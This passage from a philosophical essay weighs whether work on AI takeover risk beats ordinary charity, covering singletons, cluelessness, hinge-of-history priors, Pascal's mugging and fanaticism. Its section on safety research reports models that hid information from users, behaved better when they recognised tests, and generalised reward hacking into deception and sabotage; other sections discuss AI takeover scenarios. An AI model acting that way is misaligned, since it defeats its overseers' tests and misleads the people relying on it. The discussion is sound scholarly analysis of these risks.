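Thorstad examines three other reasons to expect safety, but finds none of them strong enough: people may become wiser, richer societies may spend more on protection, and humanity may settle other planets. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century and the total risk at 1 in 6, so people are responsible for nearly all of it. A colony on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth. Spending more on safety can also backfire, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

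He doesn't assess the most relevant reason here for thinking the dangerous period could end. In a footnote, he says that AI might end it by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks, but that the question is too difficult to address in one paper. His objections therefore don't settle whether the sudden arrival of one dominant AI could end the period, as the argument requires.

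There is a decent case that if people cause most of the danger, an agency that could watch and overrule everyone could stop most of it. Nobody could engineer a pandemic in secret, rival states would not race to deploy weapons, and great powers could not go to war with each other. This might also happen within decades, and few other routes to safety could be as fast.

Thorstad estimates that political unity would have a modest effect. A country with 5% of the world's people bears about 5% of the losses from a global disaster, so uniting the world would make preventing one at most twenty times as important to its government. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% takes a 200-fold reduction. This comparison covers only a government's motives. A singleton would also have the power to stop other people from creating risks, which no country has today, and that power could matter more than its motives.

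A singleton would still have to be extraordinarily reliable. One that removed 90% of the danger would leave a risk of 2% a century, so halving this century's risk would be worth five centuries instead of 100. Some of the remaining danger would come from the singleton itself. All its copies would share any flaw, and there would be no independent government to notice the fault or rebuild afterwards. Factions inside it might fight over its goals. It might also run an experiment that went wrong in an unforeseen way.

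Expansion into space would help against some of these failures, because a disaster would take years to travel between stars. Thorstad thinks such wide settlement is many millennia away, too late to help during a short dangerous period. MacAskill thinks the technology could arrive surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, a colony ten light years away would have to wait twenty years for a reply from home. A singleton would have to either let the colony act alone, which might make it a rival, or run it with the same AI, which would have the same flaws.

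Safety might not require a singleton. MacAskill thinks countries could use AGI to enforce treaties with one another, provided that each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey the treaties. If such treaties ended the danger, the future would be just as long if no AI ever became dominant. V₂, the value at stake without the event, would then be astronomical too, so a very long future would not in itself favour work on the event.

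### Extinction and bad rulers

Extinction is permanent, whereas a bad regime lasts only as long as someone can maintain it. Suppose again that the later risk of extinction is 0.1% a century. Dying out now would then lose 1,000 centuries' worth of value on average. A regime that made every century worthless, but had a 1% chance of collapsing in each one, would lose about 91 centuries' worth if everything returned to normal afterwards. If the regime made life miserable, each century under it would do more harm, and it could be worse than extinction even though it ended.

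Whether a bad regime can give way to something better depends on who is left. A human dictator might give up power or change his mind, though MacAskill thinks people who seize control of the world are unlikely to reflect much and are more prone than average to cruelty. If an AI has killed everyone, nobody is left to restore human values. The AI's values might drift over a million years, but there's no particular reason to expect them to drift towards ours.

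Even if humans went extinct, the future might not be empty. MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If those civilizations would be as good as ours on average, he thinks preventing extinction could be worth something like 75% less than it first appears. An AI that takes over would probably build a civilization too. Preventing a takeover therefore mainly changes who controls the future, and it has lasting value only if the AI's values would be worse than ours and would stay worse.

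In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guesses about what is good could permanently entrench mistakes that nobody can see yet. Methods that protect a good singleton from its enemies would also protect it from people trying to correct it.

MacAskill expects the events of this century to settle only about a third of the present uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be. He attributes less than half of that third, and so less than a sixth of the total, to human extinction and AI taking power from people. An AI that made its owners supreme would not count towards that sixth, because people would still be in charge.

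## Can people acting now steer the outcome?

Even if a good outcome would last a billion years, people have leverage over it only if they can act beforehand to make it more likely. In the formula, d is that increase in likelihood. People can expect d to be positive only if the outcome is still undecided, their efforts can affect it, and they can tell which direction is better.

The outcome could already be settled, for good or bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that AI companies will give a dominant AI good goals whatever anyone else does, a 40% chance that nobody could, and a 20% chance that it could still go either way. A project that adds five percentage points to the chance of success in the last case adds only one point overall. If someone gives that case a 2% chance instead, their estimate of the overall gain falls to 0.1 points, whether they think success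 is nearly assured or nearly impossible.

To steer an open outcome, people must also understand it. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape humanity's whole future but cannot know it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential. He defines a time's influence as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly, which depends on the person's knowledge and opportunities. A farmer in the Central African Republic today, for example, has little influence over AI, however much is at stake.

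### Who could change what

An employee of a leading AI company may help design the system's training methods, the tests it has to pass and the rules about who can use it. MacAskill's suggestions for Forethought include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, and security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access. An engineer might build either of these herself. But her company may not be the one that pulls ahead, and her managers can overrule her.

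An independent researcher can reach every company at once by publishing a method that works, but the companies still have to adopt it, and someone else might have found it anyway. If someone else would have found it six months later, the researcher has made it available six months sooner. Those six months could be decisive if one AI becomes dominant suddenly, but almost worthless if it happens slowly.

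Officials can sometimes change a great deal with a few words in a law or treaty. The Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", and those other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill thinks a clause in a new law or treaty could make any claim beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, and that adding it might meet little resistance. Officials also decide whether an army buys its AI from one supplier or several. These steps matter only while the strongest party obeys the law.

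Outsiders have to work through these people, by voting, campaigning, giving money or changing career. Countries can be outsiders too. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have parts of the chip industry that nobody can quickly replace, so MacAskill expects them to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion.

Once a sudden, local rise has begun, only the people inside the winning project, and perhaps their government, could still intervene. Everyone else's work would count only if the project was already using it.

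### How crowded is the field?

Qureshi cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. She puts the total higher, at a few thousand, because the count covered only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

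Funding has grown as well. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Greaves and MacAskill had found only one major funder, which was spending less than that in a year. Spending inside AI companies is harder to count, because the same work often makes a product both safer and more useful.

Uncertainty about the headcount alone has a large effect on d. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, a newcomer to a field of 3,300 does a third as much good as one joining a field of 1,100. This difference hardly matters if V is 10¹⁶ lives, but if only living people count, it removes most of the fourfold advantage that AI work had over ordinary charity in the worked example.

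Qureshi also gives a reason to join the field that doesn't depend on how many people already work in it. AI companies want to make money and release products quickly, and politicians think about the next election, so both have reasons to neglect some risks. A newcomer can probably do the most good on those risks, and the least on faults that annoy paying customers, since companies already have a reason to fix them.

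### Can research change what an AI does?

Safety research has already changed how AI systems behave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI models to reason about a set of written principles against deception before acting. In one model, o3, the training reduced the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, from 13% to 0.4% in situations unlike the ones used in training.

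In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Learning to cheat also made the models more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. The researchers largely prevented this wider misbehaviour by telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, although the models still cheated on the tasks.

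Both studies give reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to far stronger systems. The OpenAI models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so better recognition may explain part of the fall to 0.4%. In the other study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself.

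A much stronger system would probably recognise more reliably when it is being tested. Researchers also can't rehearse the situation that matters most, in which an AI really could take over and nobody could switch it off. They now make progress by finding a fault, changing the training and testing again. A gradual transition leaves time to repeat this process, but a sudden takeover allows no second attempt. The evidence that d is above zero is therefore much better for a gradual transition than for a sudden takeover.

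### Which direction is better?

Every act has effects that nobody foresees. Stopping to talk to a stranger delays both people by a minute, which can change whom they meet later and even which children are born. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves argued that people can ignore unseen effects in cases like this, because nobody has any reason to think that the effects of stopping are better or worse than those of walking on.

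She was more troubled by what she called complex cluelessness, where people have some reasons to expect one act to have much better unforeseen effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, research that makes AI more obedient could prevent an AI from taking over. But it could also make AI more profitable and so speed up its development, as some safety efforts may already have done, or give a dictator an army that never refuses an order.

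Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) applies a rule for cases where the evidence is too weak to support a single probability. Under this rule, people should use a range of probabilities, and they are required to prefer one option over another only if it does better at every probability in the range. Mogensen argued that someone who follows the rule and cares about the distant future may not be able to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than granting wishes to sick children.

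In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further by pointing out that people can't list all the possibilities they would need to weigh. Some have never occurred to them, and they picture others, such as "humans settle the galaxy", too vaguely to judge. He calls this unawareness. For example, someone who had never heard that an AI might pursue the wrong goals could sensibly want to build superintelligence quickly, to protect the world from other dangers. Learning of that one possibility would reverse their conclusion, and nobody knows how many others like it people have yet to think of.

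Suppose careful people can say only that a project changes the chance of a good outcome by between −0.1 and +0.3 percentage points. With a p of 1% and 10¹⁶ lives at stake, its expected value is between a loss of 100 billion lives and a gain of 300 billion. A larger V widens the range in both directions but doesn't show whether the expected value is positive or negative. Adding a certain benefit of 0.01 percentage points doesn't show this either, since the new range, −0.09 to +0.31, still includes zero. DiGiovanni would object that taking the midpoint, which is positive, treats the two ends as exactly balanced, and nobody has evidence for that.

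*Cluelessness*, his 2026 restatement of the argument, limits the conclusion to impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. People can still have other reasons to prevent an AI takeover, including concern for their own families.

Another response is to set aside the effects that nobody can weigh and compare the rest. Mosquito nets save children's lives within a few years, so this approach favours nets over any AI project whose benefits to living people are doubtful. DiGiovanni thinks the choice of which effects to set aside is arbitrary.

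His own view has a similar difficulty. He accepts that people can make sound judgements in familiar matters, such as how to treat a headache, but denies that they can do so for the whole future. Work on AI requires judgements that range from one kind to the other. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model lie less, and they can give reasons to think that honest AI makes a takeover less likely. They have almost no evidence about whether preventing that takeover would make the next billion years better. It is hard to say where along this chain people should stop trusting their judgement, but each step is weaker than the one before. Unawareness therefore does the most damage to the claim that AI work comes first, because that claim depends almost entirely on the last step.

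### Testing a step that looks safe

Perhaps some steps would help in almost any future. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill lists several candidates, though he expects many of his ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful. One is to write an expiry date into every major new law or institution, so that it lapses unless legislators renew it. He finds this most attractive for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, such as the rights of AIs.

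His example of success is Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first terms were temporary.

Expiry dates on laws work well if change is gradual and later legislators understand AI better than today's do. They achieve nothing if an AI suddenly takes over and ignores the law. If technology moves ten times faster than usual, a 20-year limit allows 200 years' worth of change before anyone has to review the law. MacAskill suggests that the limit could depend on the amount of computing done instead of the calendar. But during an intelligence explosion, the deadline might then arrive within months, when legislators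 would have the least time to think.

In some futures, an expiry date would make things worse. Suppose a law stops any leader from equipping the army with AI that is loyal only to him. A would-be dictator might not have the votes to repeal the law, but if it has an expiry date, he only has to block its renewal. Legislators could avoid this by putting expiry dates only on permissions, such as the right to mine asteroids, and never on protections. But companies might then rush to take as much as they could before the permission expired.

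The proposal still looks good on balance, but it could go badly in some futures. It depends on people knowing more in twenty years and still having the power to use what they know.

### Are people today so well placed?

If one dominant AI will arrive soon and decide everything afterwards, people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, estimated how surprising this would be. He supposed that stars stop forming in about a trillion years, and that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, so the expected future is at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a one-in-a-million chance.

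That is only a prior, the probability before looking at any evidence. To raise it to 10%, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill put this ratio at about 3 for a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, and statisticians regard a ratio of 100 as decisive. The evidence for a dominant AI consists mostly of informal arguments, and he doubted they could be much stronger than a good trial.

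He also compared the claim to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Anyone who did this should suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack, and people who seem to live at the most important time ever should likewise suspect their own reasoning. Some writers turn this suspicion into a formal penalty on claims of enormous influence. The Chinese statesman Li Si mistook his own time for the most important one in the third century BC, when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states and called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler conquered them, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

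MacAskill still gave the claim a probability of between 0.1% and 1%, though he called that range very made-up. The present is unusual in ways that support the claim. Humanity lives on one planet, where a person can reach almost everyone else at once, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of growth at even 2% a year, there would have to be an economy 10¹⁹ times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is at least 0.1% per century.

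Toby Ord replied beneath the essay that its conclusion depended mostly on the even prior, which he thought was the wrong choice. Once extinction or lock-in has happened, neither can happen later, so earlier centuries should start with a higher probability. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this one is about 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 on a variant that Ord prefers. He then argued for counting people instead of centuries. About one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% on the variant.

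| Prior | Chance before any evidence | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Even over a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,000 to 1 |
| Even over the first tenth of them | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 to 1 |
| Ord's, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 | 220 to 440 to 1 |
| Ord's, counting people | 2.5% to 5% | 2 to 4 to 1 |

On Ord's last prior, evidence about as strong as one ordinary trial would be enough.

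MacAskill objected that Ord's answer depends heavily on when the counting starts, which could be the industrial revolution or the first mammals. Ord's answer also implies that the decisive event has probably happened already. By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it was 1 in 2,001. Ord accepted that this was a problem, but replied that MacAskill's method makes extinction or permanent lock-in next century too unlikely, with almost no chance of either even after people have looked at the evidence.

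Both priors have serious faults, but people can divide their confidence between them. Someone who gives Ord's 5% a one-in-ten chance of being the right prior, and otherwise follows MacAskill, starts at about 0.5% and needs evidence of only 22 to 1 to reach 10%. Only people who are almost certain that the even prior is correct need evidence of 100,000 to 1.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises a different objection, to the definition in MacAskill's later chapter, which counts people as living at the hinge only if an astronomical number of others will come after them. Anyone who knew they lived at such a hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, because they would already know that humanity survives. Yet many people call this time a hinge because they think humanity might not survive it.

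Mogensen would require only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. The prior is then the average of 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of people still to come, including those alive now. This average can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average N. MacAskill put the chance of being among the million most influential people at one in a million trillion. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the top million of those still to come is at least 10% of a million in 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000, which is 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure.

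Almost all of this increase comes from futures in which people today rank highly because nobody comes after them. The correction might also make little difference if one AI became dominant. If that AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with AIs that count as people, N would still be enormous.

MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on a prior. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how to help the distant future. They would have done better to leave money to people today. Knowledge has kept growing since then, so people today should expect their successors to be even more influential.

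Mogensen replies that mistaken beliefs make people less likely to choose the best act, but don't obviously reduce the good they could have done. He also finds MacAskill's line between direct spending and investment unclear. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment, which doesn't count towards how influential a time is, but he seems to treat changing a society's values through its religion as direct spending, which does. A simpler reply is that people in 2200 won't be able to steer an AI that took over in 2040, however much they know.

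The base-rate argument is therefore strongest against people who are confident the event is coming. The event would make this century the hinge only if it happened, lasted and was open to influence, so the chance of all three can't be higher than p. If p is 1%, that chance falls within or below MacAskill's range. He thought even 0.1% might justify spending significant resources on the work that would be best if this century were the hinge.

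## Should a small chance of enormous value decide what to do?

A person who accepts a 1% chance of the event still has to ask whether her own effort will matter. In the worked example, donors with $100 million had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, so someone who gave $1,000 of that money had roughly a 1 in 10 billion chance. The chance is so small partly because the event may never happen, and partly because one gift is a tiny share of a large effort.

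It is ordinary to contribute a tiny share to a joint effort, as voters do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better party would bring benefits worth $500 to each of 50 million people. Her vote is worth $2,500 to the country on average. It will almost certainly change nothing by itself, but if a million people reason as she does, they may well swing the result. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares some work on existential risk with voting because both offer a small chance of a large benefit.

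Joining forces doesn't help if p, the chance that the event happens, is tiny. If p is one in a billion, thousands of people can do excellent work on the event and all of them will almost certainly have wasted their time.

### High stakes and ordinary odds

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God, because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics often compare work on AI to this wager. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, replied that the wager fails because its payoff is improbable, and that high stakes don't make a payoff improbable. He thought that people born before an intelligence explosion should expect plenty of medium-sized chances to affect a vast future, so they don't need to pursue tiny ones.

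Whether he is right depends on p and d. The comparison with Pascal clearly fails if the work is worth doing for the sake of people alive today, because the donors then don't need an astronomical V. Ordinary charities could save 20,000 lives with the donors' $100 million. For the work to match that, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, p × d has to be at least 1 in 400,000.

| Chance of the event (p) | Smallest d that matches ordinary charity |
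|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0025 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.025 points |
| 0.1% | 0.25 points |
| 0.01% | 2.5 points |
| 0.0001% | Impossible |

Donors whose d is too low for this test have to count future generations, but they may still be far from Pascal's position. If p is 0.1% and the field's combined work raises the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points, the field has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the future. Few people object to looking for asteroids, even though Ord puts the chance of one wiping out humanity this century lower than that.

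Yudkowsky's reply does not help anyone who would keep working on AI however low p fell. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) mentions numerous people who reasoned this way, thinking that "any imaginable probability of success" was enough to make preventing human extinction the best cause.

### Five dollars and a very large number

Yudkowsky himself had described where such reasoning leads in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside this world to kill an enormous number of people unless his victim gives him five dollars. Suppose he says 10²⁰ people, and she thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he is telling the truth. Refusing then leads to 100,000 deaths in expectation, so paying him does far more good than giving the five dollars to any charity. If she lowers the probability to one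 in 10²⁰, paying still saves one life in expectation. If she lowers it again, he can threaten more people.

She might answer that such a strange story deserves an extremely low probability. One standard method halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to specify it, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about 1 in a million. This might be enough to deal with a mugger who talks about 10¹⁰⁰ lives, because a full description of his powers could easily take more than 332 bits, and halving a probability 332 times gives about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

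But the mugger can describe a far larger number without saying much more. In Yudkowsky's example, he uses 3^^^^3. Even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A short computer program could specify either number, so the method barely reduces its probability.

Perhaps the stranger is just as likely to kill all those people if she does pay. Yudkowsky doubted that the two chances would cancel exactly, and with numbers this large, the slightest difference would outweigh everything else. He said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried more about an AI that strictly calculated expected values and had no instinct to refuse.

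The problem arises even when the stakes are finite, whereas the original wager depended on infinite ones. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* retells the wager as a dialogue in which Pascal hands over his wallet to a mugger who insists that his powers are strictly finite.

### A penalty for leverage

Robin Hanson suggested a way to stop the mugger from winning with larger numbers. In a world of N people, only a few can ever be in a position to decide what happens to all the others. Someone who knows nothing about her own place in that world should therefore start with about a 1 in N chance of being one of them. Multiplying this chance by the N lives at stake gives

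(1 ÷ N) × N = 1

and N cancels. The mugger now needs evidence. If he does something that is a thousand times as likely if he is honest as if he is lying, paying him saves a thousand lives in expectation, whether he has threatened 10²⁰ people or 10¹⁰⁰.

Yudkowsky objected that someone who accepts this penalty may be unable to respond to strong evidence. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and then tears a hole in the sky to prove his powers. The penalty makes his claim so improbable that his victim would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe it, far more than a human brain could take in, so she still thinks he is lying. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly but also imply that people's descendants could create a googolplex of lives. She has to reject the equations for the same reason.

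Yudkowsky then found that the penalty need not lead to such foolish behaviour. If the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest as when he is lying, paying him saves a billion lives in expectation, so she should pay. But Yudkowsky was uneasy that she would be paying while almost certain that the mugger was lying. In her position, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, which breaks the usual rules for updating beliefs. He still knew of no better starting point than a penalty for leverage combined with one for complexity, and he called the problem "wide open".

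The numbers in the AI debate are far smaller than a googolplex. Yudkowsky supposed that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 100 billion people had lived so far. He put the starting probability of being one of those early people at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking around a room is enough to convince a person that she lives on Earth before any of that future has happened.

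However, she can't tell by looking around a room whether a vast future will follow. Suppose she thinks humanity is equally likely to end about now, after 100 billion lives in total, or to reach 10¹⁶ lives. Her surroundings look the same in both cases, but in the longer history, a person picked at random from everyone who ever lives is 100,000 times less likely to live this early. If she applies the penalty here, her probability for the longer history falls to about 1 in 100,000. The expected number of future lives is then about 100 billion, and it would be the same if the longer history contained 10³⁸ lives.

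With 100 billion lives at stake, the donors' $100 million would save a million lives through AI work, compared with 20,000 through ordinary charities. AI work would be 50 times better rather than five million times better, and if d were a hundred times lower, it would be worse than ordinary charities. Philosophers disagree about whether people should reason from their place in history like this. But if they should, the answer depends on d even when V is very large.

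### Correcting rough estimates

Karnofsky's objection, in the 2011 GiveWell post, doesn't depend on anyone's place in history. He asked readers to compare a new restaurant that has three five-star reviews with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is the safer choice, because a few enthusiastic reviews could be luck. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its overall average, to each beer's real ones. The new restaurant would score 3.97 by that method, and the older one 4.70.

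He thought donors should treat estimates of a charity's impact the same way. They begin with a prior, in this case a view of how much good projects usually do, and then move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

adjusted value = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

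Here m is the average of the prior and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely projects vary. The new estimate is x, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.

Suppose that projects do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an AI project does 1,000 units, but the standard deviation of the error is also 1,000. The adjusted value is

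(1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

so the donor should treat the project as almost exactly average. A more precise estimate would change her mind.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 500.5 |

More evidence reduces the error, but slowly. Averaging a hundred independent estimates of 1,000, each with an error of 1,000, gives a combined error of 100, and this raises the adjusted value to only 1.1.

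Under this approach, the more the mugger claims, the less his claim is worth. Karnofsky assumed a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X units with a standard error of X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 units is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Many people instead assume that a wild estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and a 0.01% chance of being right. Karnofsky thought this looked cautious but was far too generous, because 0.01% of X can still be made as large as you like by raising X.

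He also worried that if donors rank charities by raw estimates, a charity has good reason to announce that it works on the most promising problem and then keep quiet about its results.

### How rare are very good projects?

Toby Ord, commenting beneath the post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but thought that Karnofsky was using the wrong kind of prior for Pascal's mugging. Under a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a project being worth 1,000 units is less than one divided by a number with 200,000 digits. A donor who adopts this prior has practically ruled out such projects before looking at any. Ord pointed out that some health programmes save nearly as much money as they cost, or more, so the good they do per dollar has no upper limit.

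Under a fat-tailed prior, very large values are rare but possible. Suppose one project in 10,000 does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the rest do 1. If the evidence for a project is 100 times as likely to appear when the project is one of the best as when it is not, the chance that it is one of the best rises to about 1%. Its expected value is then about 11 units per dollar. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely, the expected value would be about 500.

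The result depends on how quickly projects become rarer as their value increases. If projects ten times as good are a hundred times as rare, a larger claim with the same evidence adds less to the expected value. If they are exactly ten times as rare, the size of the claim makes no difference, as under Hanson's penalty. If they are only twice as rare, larger claims add more to the expected value, and the mugger's argument succeeds again. There is no record of projects that changed the whole future, so nobody can work out the right rate from past cases.

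Karnofsky noted that his method also works for log-normal distributions, which apply the bell curve to orders of magnitude. The result is less drastic than with an ordinary bell curve. Suppose about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one, and a donor estimates that AI work is five million times as good as the typical project. If that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the adjusted median is about five times as good as the typical project. If it could easily be wrong by only a factor of ten, the adjusted median is about 2,200 times as good. Ord thought that even a log-normal prior was wrong for the mugger. But for AI work, the reliability of p and d matters far more under this prior than adding a few more zeros to V.

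### The price of ignoring tiny chances

One simple rule is to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million. This would avoid fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain, modest good if the outcome is valuable enough. According to a forum post summarizing a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest against their own position. But rules that avoid fanaticism have problems too.

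In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives him ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The man accepts. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

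Each trade looks like an improvement, but making all of them looks like a disaster. Anyone who evaluates gambles has to accept one of three uncomfortable positions. The first is recklessness, which means accepting every trade. The second is timidity, which means refusing one of the trades however large the gain, even though it adds only a tiny risk. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes "better" a very strange relation.

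A rule that ignores small chances is timid. In the worked example, each donor of $1,000 who followed it would ignore her 1 in 10 billion chance. If 100,000 donors all followed it, nobody would fund a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which is well above the cutoff. What the rule ignores also depends on how finely people describe the possibilities. They could divide a good future that has a 10% chance of happening into a billion more detailed futures and then ignore every one.

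Beckstead and Thomas fix this last problem by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But the results are still absurd close to the cutoff. A chance just below the cutoff of creating 10⁸⁰ lives counts as no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value the world can contain. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people would then be almost worthless if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. People in a near-perfect society might also have to neglect one another, because a small benefit to everyone would add almost nothing if their world were already close to the limit. They might do better to help a few people in a way that worked only if their history books were false and the past had been terrible.

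Recklessness also causes problems. Consider a gamble with a one-half chance of paying 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of paying 4, a one-eighth chance of paying 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, though every prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore give back any prize she won for another try. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, so she could not object to the low probability in Pascal's original wager.

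Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds the reckless side more plausible. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain. She can instead fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson defends funding it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that this feels wrong, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

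Studies like this are a good reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. They are also a reason to distrust the probability estimates a fanatic has to use, because someone who can't feel the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 is unlikely to know whether a project's chance of success is 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁵.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against fanaticism on different grounds, saying that people live only once and don't have time for long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their gambles can average out across the world even if no single life is long enough. This works for gambles that succeed or fail independently, but it is much less reassuring about a single event, because everyone who works on it faces the same outcome.

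People who think p is about 1% don't need to settle most of this dispute. If their whole field has a 1 in 1,000 or even a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, it would be above the cutoff of 1 in 100,000 that Beckstead and Thomas use as an example. Defending AI work requires fanaticism only if the field's combined chance is far smaller than that.

### Dividing the money

A donor may be unsure whether future people count as much as living ones, or whether tiny chances should count at all. If she averages the competing views, the one with the largest numbers determines the result. Suppose she is 99% confident that only living people matter and 1% confident that all 10¹⁶ future lives do. On the second view, $100 million of AI work in the worked example saves 100 billion lives. One per cent of that is a billion, far more than the 20,000 she could save through ordinary charities. Beckstead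 and Thomas make the general point that people who handle uncertainty about values by maximizing expected value, and who give a reckless theory any credence, have to be reckless themselves.

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led, adopted a compromise that it called worldview diversification. It divides its money among several views that seem plausible, then tries to do as much good as possible with each share by that view's standards. A donor who splits $100 million evenly between AI work and health charities saves about 10,000 lives through the charities, whatever happens with AI. If someone then persuades her that the future could hold 10²⁴ lives instead of 10¹⁶, she still spends $50 million on AI, because the split doesn't depend on the size of that estimate.

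The split also limits the damage from bad reasoning. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes an approach in which people are more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning, even if their estimated probability of success is the same. A donor who follows it could give AI work a smaller share because little evidence supports d, without claiming to know that d is zero.

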